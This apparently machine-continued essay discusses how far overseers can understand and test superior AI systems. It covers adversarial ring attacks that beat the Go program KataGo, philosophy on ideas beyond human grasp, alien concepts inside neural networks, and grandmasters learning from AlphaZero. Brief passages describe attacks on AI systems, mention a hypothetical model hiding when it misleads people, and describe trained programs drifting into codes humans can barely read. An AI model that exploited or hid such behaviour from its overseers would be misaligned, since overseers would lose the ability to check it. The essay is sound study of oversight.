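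The second defence was an arms race in which a KataGo program and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The final program could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at the same depth of search. A new adversary, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. That fell to 4% when the defender examined 4,096, so the arms race had helped somewhat. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The resulting program played at the level of top humans but lost to a ring attack 78% of the time.

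Defending against any single attack was easy, but the programs couldn't recognise the next version. The versions differed so little that a person who knew the trick could deal with all of them about equally well. A beginner can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's advice applies here, since it would be silly to conclude from the rings that KataGo is bad at Go. But an overseer often cares more about a system's worst performance than its average one, especially if someone has a reason to look for its weaknesses. KataGo's record against professionals did not reveal this weakness, and more such games might never have revealed it. The result also offers limited hope to anyone facing a hostile superior mind, which may have a weakness that simple tactics can exploit. But finding this one required a copy of KataGo that did not change while the adversary practised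 on it, and a hostile system would be unlikely to provide such a copy.

### What people expect from a few answers

If AI has an unfamiliar mix of abilities, people who judge it by a few answers will often be wrong about its other answers. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these judgments in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024). Participants saw whether a person or a model had answered one question correctly and then judged how that person or model would do on another. The study collected nearly 19,000 such judgments across 79 kinds of task.

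People generalised consistently, so software could predict their judgments fairly well. But those judgments matched some models better than others. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

For example, suppose that users trust a weak model with 20 tasks out of 100 and it gets 19 right. A strong model impresses them, so they trust it with 80 and it gets 70 right. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 10, the weak model scores 19 − 10 = 9 points and the strong one scores 70 − 100 = −30. The strong model does far more correct work, but users would still have been better off with the weak one because the strong model's ten errors fall where people don't expect them.

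Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux reached a compatible result in *Human Learning about AI*, finding that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. People therefore underrate a system that fails at something easy for humans and overrate one that succeeds at something hard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn about the same two errors, which probably matter more for overseers than for ordinary users. Ordinary users can learn from experience which tasks a tool handles badly, but an overseer deciding whether to let a system run a power station needs to be right the first time.

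Both studies used systems that are well out of date. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, which could make people's expectations more accurate. It could also make people more trusting, so that the remaining mistakes do more damage.

### Tasks that are hard to check

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI performs better on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones and that the gap is growing. A task is verifiable if there is a reliable way to check the answer, as with a formal proof or a program that has to pass certain tests. Planning a research programme is open-ended because experts may disagree for years about whether the plan was good.

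A plausible reason for such a gap is that developers improve models partly by having them attempt a task many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. A proof checker can grade a million attempts overnight, but nobody can grade research programmes on that scale. METR's finding that models were still poor at designing new tests of AI fits this explanation.

If this is right, the common factor in benchmark scores may partly reflect which abilities researchers can measure easily. Most benchmarks need answers that a computer can mark, so they leave out much of the work on which models are weakest. Scores on such benchmarks can't show whether open-ended abilities keep up with the rest.

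The gap is hard to measure, however, for the same reason that it exists. When judges disagree about what good work looks like, real progress may not show up in their scores. A more capable mind's best research plan might even look poor to people who couldn't see why it would work. A low score on an open-ended task is therefore weaker evidence of inability than a failed proof, though this is no reason to assume that a bad-looking plan is good.

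### What would settle the matter

There are no correct weights for different abilities, but experiments could show how much the choice of weights matters in practice. How much it matters depends on why benchmark scores rise together.

Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who improve it improve everything, and a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are separate and developers work on each because customers want models that can do everything. The scores would look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent one in a second, weaker factor, which it jokingly calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and most of them are versions of Claude. Anthropic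 had concentrated on coding, and its models of 2024 and 2025 apparently didn't become exceptional at mathematics too without a separate effort. Claude's part in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Pagel describes, shows how quickly such a weakness can disappear, but not whether mathematics improved by itself or because Anthropic worked on it.

Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for, and testing whether the general factor predicts the scores. Outsiders rarely know what a model has seen in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. People also tend to publicise new benchmarks on which the best models fail, and a collection of those would make the general factor look weaker than it is.

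Developers could run a cleaner experiment because they control the training. They could train copies of one model on different subjects, such as mathematics, negotiation and robot control, and test every copy on all of them. They would have to name the tests in advance, to avoid choosing convenient examples afterwards, and include some open-ended tasks with several independent judges. Adversaries like those in the Go studies should also attack each copy, since average scores could rise together while the worst failures remained as bad as before.

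If the copy trained only on mathematics also became much better at negotiating and at loading a dishwasher, overseers would have good reason to treat a high mathematics score as a warning about untested abilities. If it improved only at mathematics and a few closely related subjects, they would have to test for each dangerous ability separately, including any they had not yet thought of.

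## Whether some ideas of a superior mind are beyond human grasp

Overseers can test a system for a dangerous ability only after somebody has thought of that ability. When nobody has, the reason is usually a lack of time or imagination. But some philosophers believe there are truths that no human could think of, or understand even if a better mind explained them. If they are right, a superior mind could act for reasons its overseers could never understand.

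### What "beyond us" can mean

People may be unlikely to think of an idea even if they could easily learn it. Pierucci and colleagues mention research directions that make scientific sense but would probably never be suggested by existing groups of researchers. Scientists could assess such a suggestion as soon as they read it. A householder from a thousand years ago who sees no point in an air conditioner would need to learn more first, but lessons in physics would enable him to understand it. Chess grandmasters have similarly learned new ideas from a machine.

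Other ideas may be too large for one person. A reader who finished the 250,000-page Riemann proof that Alpöge imagined would have forgotten most of the beginning, even if no single page was unusually hard. A thousand mathematicians could read 250 pages each and together vouch for the proof, but none of them would understand all of it.

The strongest claim is that no human could ever have a certain idea, however much time, teaching or equipment they had. This is usually called cognitive closure, the inability of a kind of mind to form the concepts it would need to understand something. Teaching helps with an idea that people merely haven't thought of, and summaries, computers and a division of labour help with one that is too large, but only a different kind of mind would help with cognitive closure. Writers on the subject often give examples of one of these difficulties and draw conclusions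 about another.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that people could never be in a position to say that another mind had radically different concepts. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued against the popular view that distant cultures, or scientists before and after a revolution in their field, sort the world into categories so different that neither side can translate the other. He pointed out that people who hold this view generally explain the foreign categories in plain English.

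Davidson assumed that speakers whose languages translate into each other share a conceptual scheme, so a completely different scheme would belong to a language that we couldn't translate at all. He then asked what would make it a language rather than noise. One answer is that it organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts, and a language that picked out the same things as ours would be at least partly translatable. The other answer is that its sentences fit the evidence. Davidson argued that fitting all possible evidence amounts to being true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

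He doubted that anyone understands truth apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed a test for theories of truth. A theory for German, for instance, has to imply that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. The last three words of that sentence translate the German into English. If we couldn't translate a language, we would have nothing to put in their place, so we wouldn't know what it would mean to call its sentences true.

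Parts of one language might still have no match in another. Davidson replied that nobody can interpret a stranger without assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true, because an interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together. If a companion with good eyesight calls a ketch a "handsome yawl", he is probably using the word "yawl" differently rather than mistaking the position of a mast. Where disagreement remains, no evidence forces us to attribute it to different concepts rather than different opinions.

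One objection uses a chain of translators. Perhaps humans could translate Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, although no human could translate Plutonian directly. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly. An overseer who asks one AI system to explain the ideas of a more advanced one should have the same doubt.

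Davidson's argument works best as a warning about when we can recognize knowledge that we lack. If a system produced only signals that nobody could translate, we would have no grounds for saying that it knew things we didn't. But if it also built a working engine on principles that no engineer could follow, its success would be some reason to think that it had got something right.

The phrase "our language" is also ambiguous, because languages grow. English speakers in 1700 had no words for facts about electrons, but later speakers added them. Davidson can fairly count such facts as translatable if "our language" includes later additions. But this assumes that people can always learn whatever the language needs to add, which is the point in dispute.

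### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel treated Davidson as a modern idealist, someone who thinks reality can't extend beyond what minds like ours could conceive. Nagel asked readers to consider people with a permanent mental age of nine. They could never understand much of mathematics, but it would still be true. If one of them believed there were truths that nobody like him could grasp, he would be right. Nagel saw no reason why we couldn't be in the same position relative to more capable beings.

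Nagel's claim depends on what "conceivable by us" means, which *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) works out in detail. By "us" Nagel apparently means people whose mental faculties are not dramatically better or worse than his own. Someone who has never seen or heard of snow can't yet conceive of it falling but could learn to, so snow falling is possibly conceivable by that person. An idea that people could understand only if their faculties improved dramatically isn't conceivable by us, because the improved people would no longer count as us. On this definition, someone who uses a notebook is presumably still human, but someone whose brain has been rebuilt is not. Cases in between, such as a memory implant, could go either way, so the dispute about human limits is partly about who counts as human.

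In AskPhilosophers' *Do you think that there are things humans cannot understand*, a reader suggests that nine-year-olds fail to understand advanced physics only because they haven't had the time or information. Nagel's word "permanent" is meant to rule out that explanation, and some people have intellectual disabilities that no amount of teaching would remove. Some people therefore cannot grasp ideas that others can. But it doesn't follow that for every mind there are ideas it cannot grasp. There could be a threshold above which a mind can eventually learn anything, with most adults above it.

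Edward objects instead that Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in inconceivable truths but never answers Davidson's argument from Tarski. In the same way, someone could explain why people find free will intuitive without refuting determinism. Edward then gives an example that avoids this dispute. A child who can play chess watches a player resign because the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The players explain how and show her on the board, but she can't follow. Tests show that she never will, except in simple positions. Yet she already has every concept in the explanation, such as king, move and check.

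*Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* adds that the child can follow a checkmate in two moves but not in four, because the justification is too long. If the losing side has three replies at each turn, a forced mate in two involves 3 lines of play and a forced mate in four 27. Similarly, every statement a superior mind makes might translate into English, as Davidson requires, even if no human could understand some of the translations, as Nagel suspected.

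This shows that the two positions are compatible, but it replaces a missing concept with a lack of capacity. With a pencil and enough patience, the child could check all 27 lines one at a time and become certain that the mate is forced. She probably still wouldn't see, as the players do at a glance, that the king is trapped behind its own pawns.

### McGinn on cognitive closure

Another philosopher, Colin McGinn, defended the stronger idea that people can never acquire some concepts. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't enable it to grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real.

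McGinn imagines a mind that works as Hume thought human minds do, so that every idea copies something it has perceived. It could not form an idea of atoms, because it has never perceived one. It could watch salt dissolve and wonder why, but it could never find out, because the explanation involves atoms. A mind can therefore recognise a problem whose solution it cannot grasp. It may also mistake its own limits for something mysterious in nature.

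McGinn thinks humans are in this position when they ask how brains produce consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must explain it, but people looking inward find only their experiences, with no sign of how these depend on the brain. He also argues that a complete theory would explain how a bat's brain gives rise to the experience of navigating by sonar. To understand that theory, people would apparently have to know what the experience is like. They can't form a concept of it, just as someone born blind can't form the concept of seeing red, so it seems they can't understand the complete theory either.

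McGinn grants that a long history of failure only suggests that a problem is beyond human grasp. He discusses Locke, who believed that the true science of matter would always be beyond people, and admits that Locke now looks wrong. Inferring from 160 years of failed attempts that the Riemann hypothesis is beyond proof would be a similar mistake.

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) argues that McGinn confuses having a true account of something with having an account that makes sense to us. A student can fully grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, although it is false. People may also be able to write down a true theory that never makes intuitive sense to them. McGinn wants to show that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach, but his evidence is mostly that every candidate theory leaves people bewildered.

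Quantum mechanics may be such a case, since physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions but disagree about what kind of world it describes. If a superior mind gave people a theory of consciousness, they might likewise be able to test and use it without feeling that they understood it. They would be better off than McGinn expects, though they might find it hard to tell when somebody had applied the theory to a case it didn't cover.

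### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects cognitive closure for human beings. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind can understand. He draws an analogy with universal computers. Any machine that passes a modest threshold can imitate every other, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks explanation has a similar threshold, which humans have crossed. He accepts that a superior mind could think faster and remember more, but thinks people can make up the difference with writing and computers. He regards the idea of a higher kind of understanding that humans could never reach as little better than belief in the supernatural.

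*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) suggests sorting minds into classes by the complexity of the explanations they can handle, so that some minds could understand every other mind in their class. It leaves the definition of these classes to later work. At present, then, universality in explanation is only an analogy to universality in computation. Alan Turing could prove that universal computers exist because he had first defined computation precisely, and nobody has defined explanation with comparable precision.

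Computational universality means that a person with enough time and paper could carry out any computation, but it doesn't guarantee that she would understand it. A large language model may carry out a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word. Doing them by hand, at one a second and without sleep, would take her about 32,000 years. By the end she would have followed every step and could be certain that the model would have chosen that word, but she might still have no idea why. The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980 by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese using rules for matching symbols, but understands no Chinese.

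The same gap appears in much shorter calculations. One person can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time and get 5,050. Another notices that 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, and so on for fifty pairs. Both get the right answer, but only the second knows how to find the total for any even number of terms without adding them all.

Deutsch can reply that people don't have to follow steps blindly. They can ask why the total comes out as it does, and somebody will eventually think of the pairs. That is plausible when there is a short reason to find, but Wolfram emphasised in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) that often there isn't one. Many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that in general the only way to learn what they will do is to run them step by step. Where this holds, a superior mind can run the process faster but has no insight that people lack.

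According to Wolfram, brains survive by exploiting pockets of reducibility, his term for exceptions to computational irreducibility, and concepts are names for some of these pockets. Human languages typically have about 30,000 common words. A larger brain might work with millions of concepts, and he thinks neural networks may already contain millions of clusters of activity that behave somewhat like concepts, most of them with no word in any language. He leaves open whether these clusters would be useful outside the network where they formed. If some are, they would be the hard cases for Deutsch's view, because a larger mind could treat as a single idea something that takes thousands of pages to explain to a person.

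Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the limits of human thinking make some AI decisions incomprehensible to people. Suppose a neural network decides on a loan by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 might have changed the decision. One that lists all hundred facts and their weights is accurate but too complicated to be useful. Programmers could in principle turn any network into a huge tree of "if" statements, but Yampolskiy says this would make it only "human-readable not human-understandable". He also cites work that models human thinking as much more restricted, in practice, than a universal computer.

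This is a fair reply to Deutsch, provided it is about practice. An overseer who has to approve a plan by Friday gains nothing from being able to understand it in ten thousand years. Both men could be right, because Deutsch is talking about what people could understand with unlimited time and memory, which real overseers never have.

Yampolskiy also offers a proof that some decisions have no simple explanation, because most strings of zeros and ones can't be compressed. There are far fewer short strings than long ones, so fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. But the decisions of trained networks may not resemble typical strings. A network that does well on new cases must have picked up regularities, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, and regularities make compression possible. Even so, compression isn't sufficient for understanding, since a zip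 file is shorter than the original but harder to read.

Yampolskiy also sets a very high standard by asking for complete understanding of a perfectly accurate explanation. People can't give such an explanation even of how they recognise a face. Overseers can often manage with less. They can find out whether the applicant's religion affected the loan by changing only that entry and running the network again. Yampolskiy mentions that a system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but he thinks developers should discourage this because the decisions would be worse. An overseer might reasonably accept somewhat worse decisions in order to be able to check them.

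### Whether capable minds arrive at the same concepts

People would have less to learn about a superior mind if all capable minds ended up with roughly the same concepts. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued in 1985 that we could probably talk to intelligent aliens, because they would face the same limits on space, time and materials as we do. They would need economical ways to represent objects, causes and goals. He also thought that certain ideas, such as arithmetic, are so much simpler than any alternative with the same uses that every developing intelligence would come across them. As evidence, he described exploring the simplest possible computing machines with his student Daniel Bobrow. Of the first few thousand, most stopped, erased their data or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all did the same kind of counting.

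At about the same time, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that species living in the same world could develop different sciences, because what a species investigates depends on its senses, needs and surroundings. Jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea with few solid objects might develop a geometry of flexible shapes without fixed lengths. Their mathematics might use comparisons such as "more" and "less" instead of numbers.

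Minsky's argument is more convincing for very basic ideas, where there are few alternatives. We can infer little about larger machines from a survey of tiny ones, because the number of possible designs grows so quickly with size. A superior mind could also share all our simplest ideas and still have others that we lack, and those would make it hard to follow.

Neural networks provide some evidence on this question. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality even when they learn from different kinds of data. In one test, the researchers gave pictures to a vision network and the pictures' captions to a language network, then measured how much the two networks agreed on which other items were most similar to each item. Agreement rose as the language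 models improved, but reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and the researchers said it was unclear whether this was strong or weak.

Fabian Gröger and colleagues challenged the hypothesis in 2026 and named their own version after Aristotle. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gröger's team found that measures of similarity between networks must be corrected for model size. After the correction, the evidence for overall convergence was much weaker, but the networks still matched in which items they placed close together. Similarly, two maps of a town could show the same next-door neighbours but put the districts in different places.

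Even the remaining agreement is hard to interpret. Most of these networks learned from text and photographs that people made, so they may resemble each other because they all resemble us. Research on smell suggests that some of the agreement also comes from the world itself. Pierucci and colleagues describe a network that learned to arrange molecules by smell, and whose arrangement also predicts how the noses and brains of distantly related animals respond to them. They also caution that two networks could converge on exactly the same distinction without humans being able to understand it.

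### Alien concepts in neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the optimistic view most clearly. They point out that people could learn some of the concepts that a machine uses and humans don't, with effort or a good explanation. They use "alien concepts" only for those that affect the machine's behaviour but that nobody could put into human terms. They conjecture that neural networks with general intelligence have few or no important alien concepts. The strong version of this conjecture is that people can understand everything that matters to how such a system behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory, while the weak version is that they can understand most of it.

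The paper doesn't argue that either version is true. It argues that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings, can succeed only if at least the weak version is true. That gives researchers a reason to hope for the conjecture and to test it, but no reason to believe it. Even if the weak version is true, it might not be enough for an overseer. Researchers could explain 95% of a system's behaviour and find that its decisions about when to mislead people fell in the other 5%.

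Pierucci and colleagues take seriously the opposite possibility, that a model may represent and use a distinction for which people have no adequate concept, which they call a xeno-representation. Researchers could locate one without being able to interpret it, as the blind man could with fire. They suggest looking for a structure that appears reliably in many contexts, changes the model's behaviour when researchers alter it, and resists every attempt to label it. Researchers would have to compare the effects of these alterations with those of random alterations of the same size, because disturbing a network almost anywhere changes what it does. They would also need to confirm any effect on fresh data, since a search through enough patterns will turn up a few striking ones by chance.

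One of the paper's imaginary examples is a pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, to a musical phrase that seems about to resolve and doesn't, to an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and to a late step that changes the result of a program. "A broken expectation" roughly describes all four, but the model might be using something more exact that predicts its behaviour better than any phrase people could find.

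The paper supports its case with a counting argument. If the activity inside a network consists of exact real numbers, the network has infinitely many possible states, and any set of those states counts as a property that its state could have. Georg Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members, so an infinite set of states has too many properties to list one after another, even in an endless list. Finite descriptions can be listed this way, in order of length. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

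Real networks have finitely many states, but even a small network has an enormous number of properties. Ten units that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Each set of states defines a property, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. Only about 10¹⁴³ texts of 100 characters can be written with 26 letters and a space, so almost none of the properties has a description that short.

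Pierucci and colleagues recognise that this argument doesn't show that any trained model contains a xeno-representation. Most of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that the network never treats alike. A box of 1,024 marbles has just as many subsets, but that doesn't give the box alien concepts. The argument is about what is possible, and training determines which few possibilities a network uses.

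Another problem with measuring human understanding by finite descriptions is that a person can have a description of something without understanding it. The explanation of the four-move checkmate is finite, but the child can't understand it. Everything a real model computes also has a finite description, however long, because the numbers that make up the trained network and the instructions for running it fit in a file. For real models, then, the counting argument applies only to ideas that are too large for people. It doesn't support the claim that some ideas would be beyond people regardless of size.

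The question is hard to settle by experiment, because interpreting a pattern shows that it isn't alien, whereas failing to interpret it may only mean that nobody has found the right description yet. The successes so far are also a biased sample. Researchers usually choose a human concept, such as refusal or truthfulness, and look for it inside the model, so they could hardly have found anything else. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no aliens in such a large universe, and suggest that the explanation may be where people have been looking.

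Ideas beyond human grasp are probably easier to find in models trained for success at a task than in models that learn mainly from human writing. The paper describes earlier experiments in which programs trained together on a shared task invented signals that worked almost perfectly but that people could barely interpret. In others, programs that began with ordinary human language drifted away from it once their training rewarded only success at the task. People might still have learned those codes with enough effort, but this kind of training rewards distinctions that are useful to another machine, whether or not any human could understand them.

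## What people have learned from systems that outperform them

We can better judge whether an idea is beyond people when they have had a stronger mind to learn it from. For years, chess and Go players have been able to learn from programs that beat all of them. Game results show whether an idea works, and professionals have reason to keep up because those who fall behind lose. If even the best players had learned nothing from the programs, that would be some evidence for cognitive closure. They seem to have learned something, but it is hard to say how much of it is new understanding.

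### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the program's network nevertheless contains many human chess concepts. This fits Minsky's expectation that different minds facing the same problem will come across the same simple ideas.

The overlap with human concepts may be smaller in the parts of a network that contribute most to its strength. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65% from its deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. Guessing would give 50% if half the positions contained a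 concept.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They treated a concept as a set of weights on the units in one layer of the network. To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and picks the line it rates highest. The researchers compared that line with worse ones from the same search, and looked for weights, mostly zeros, that gave the better line a higher weighted total at every step.

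Suppose a layer has three units, with activity (2, 5, 1) in the better line and (2, 3, 4) in the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give totals of 5 and 3, which separates the two lines using only the second unit. One of the real layers has 16,384 units, and the weights have to work for a whole sequence of positions.

Many sets of weights found this way represent familiar ideas, or something that matters in only one position. To avoid familiar ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. Whatever separated them was something AlphaZero had learned late.

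They then checked whether a weaker player could learn each concept, using an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less, so it was learning something specific to the concept.

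The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers extracted basic patterns of network activity from AlphaZero's games and from games between human grandmasters, and kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those from the human games.

The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100. Some of the rejected candidates were probably worthless, or so basic that even early versions of AlphaZero had mastered them. But ideas that a weaker network can't learn from examples are the kind that people might also be unable to learn, and the method discards them before anyone sees them. The study can therefore show that some of AlphaZero's ideas are teachable, but not what share of them are.

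### What the grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters had won a world championship title of some kind. Each first tried to solve puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, a third of which were the repeats in the study phase.

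| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

(The published gain for the fourth grandmaster is 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16, or 44%, better than the printed 7 of 15.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, and moves it to e3 only after Black pushes a pawn to drive it away. This looks like a wasted move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the training and two of four afterwards.

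Strong players know that they can provoke a weakness and that a queen sacrifice sometimes works. They had not thought of using the two together here, against the usual advice to develop pieces and keep material. The grandmasters called such ideas "something new" and "not natural", but could follow them.

The scores are weaker evidence than the chess. Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. If nobody had learned anything and improving and getting worse were equally likely, the chance of at least eight improvements among the ten changes would be about 1 in 18. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since the counts imply at least 0.3, but luck alone is an unlikely explanation even with the larger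 figure.

More seriously, the grandmasters may have learned something other than the concepts. After seeing a dozen solutions full of quiet, odd-looking moves, a player could do better on later puzzles just by looking for similar moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that players at this level look for such moves anyway. The researchers also used different puzzles before and after showing the solutions. They assigned the puzzles at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with only four in each set, one set could easily have been harder.

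A control group would help with both problems. Some grandmasters could study random positions from AlphaZero's games instead of positions chosen for a concept, and then take the same test. Schut and colleagues made this comparison with their student neural network, but not with the grandmasters. World champions are scarce and have little time, and the researchers call their study a proof of concept.

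The researchers also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a reasonable standard in chess, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster. But a player can choose the right move for the wrong reason, or a different move that would work just as well against a human. The method would be harder to use on a system's business plans, because an overseer who agrees with the system more often hasn't made progress if the system is wrong or dishonest.

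### Go after move 37

The most famous idea that people got from a machine is a move in Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On its 37th move in the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players had long thought that such a move gave away too much territory. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play there about one time in 10,000. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and later the match.

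Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that a general concept people have yet to understand lay behind AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. They may be right, but one move is weak evidence for a concept. Deep Blue's odd rook move in 1997 also looked deep, but it came from a bug. In the fourth game of the 2016 AlphaGo match, Lee won after finding a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played, and nobody concluded that he had a concept no machine could acquire.

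The long record of professional games is more informative. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. They found that players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from earlier games more often, and their new moves were better than those players had introduced before the programs appeared.

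This study has the large sample that the chess study lacks, but it can't separate understanding from memory. Professionals practise with programs much like the one used to score them, so a player who memorised the machine's favourite openings would score higher without having any new ideas. Shin and colleagues also had no comparison group of professionals who had never heard of AlphaGo. Their results fit the view that the machines encouraged people to drop some traditional rules and explore. That may be one of the more useful ways a stronger player can help a weaker one, since people can explore on their own once they know that a rule has exceptions.

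People who imitate a system can also copy its mistakes. A player who trusted KataGo completely would have no reason to worry about the ring attacks it failed to detect.

### Coining words for machine concepts

Chess teachers can show a position and let the pupil work out the idea. With a language model, it is often unclear what to show, and researchers tend to use the closest human word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think this is a mistake. Researchers once named a unit in a model the "sentiment neuron" because its activity rose and fell with how positive a text was. A made-up name would have reminded them that what the unit tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

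They propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A term for the exact arrangement of the chairs round one table would be too narrow, and "thing" is too broad. A good word falls between the two and can combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

In reply to objections, the paper argues that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, not close it as some people expect, because by definition people don't yet know how to do what such systems do. It also argues that a complete map of a network's parts may not be enough to understand the network, since neuroscientists have the full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the animal. Finally, it defends the use of abstraction on the grounds that nobody would try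 to explain a machine atom by atom.

The hardest objection to answer is that English already has enough words, because people can describe an unfamiliar concept at length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such a description may always be possible, which is a large concession because it leaves only length as the problem. But length still matters. They ask readers to imagine describing a house every time they wanted to mention one. The child who can't follow a checkmate in four moves would also do better with a name for the pattern than with 27 lines of play.

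As the paper notes, a new word only lets people refer to a machine concept. They would still have to study many cases to grasp it.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (October 2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma, a small language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained it on examples in which a request using that word was followed by, say, a one-sentence answer. The training changed only the numbers that represent the new word. The method worked well for most of the seven simple concepts they tested. On average, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its normal answers to the examples.

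The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of the word that produced single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer" in ordinary English, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini, a larger Google model, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that has much the same effect on models as the trained word, though people see no connection between the two.

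Single words usually worked less well, with the best synonym for each concept closing 39% of the gap on average. The researchers also asked Gemma a dozen questions about each new word and had a stronger model turn the answers into a longer description. Those descriptions closed 83% of the gap. But for a word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the description closed only 32%.

"Lack" may be less alien than it sounds, since people who know the answer can see how a word for something missing might suggest brevity. Both models also come from Google, so they may have picked up the same quirk from similar training. The more important limit is that the researchers chose the concepts themselves, and all seven were human ones, such as flattery and refusal, so the experiment tested whether a model could describe something that people already understood.

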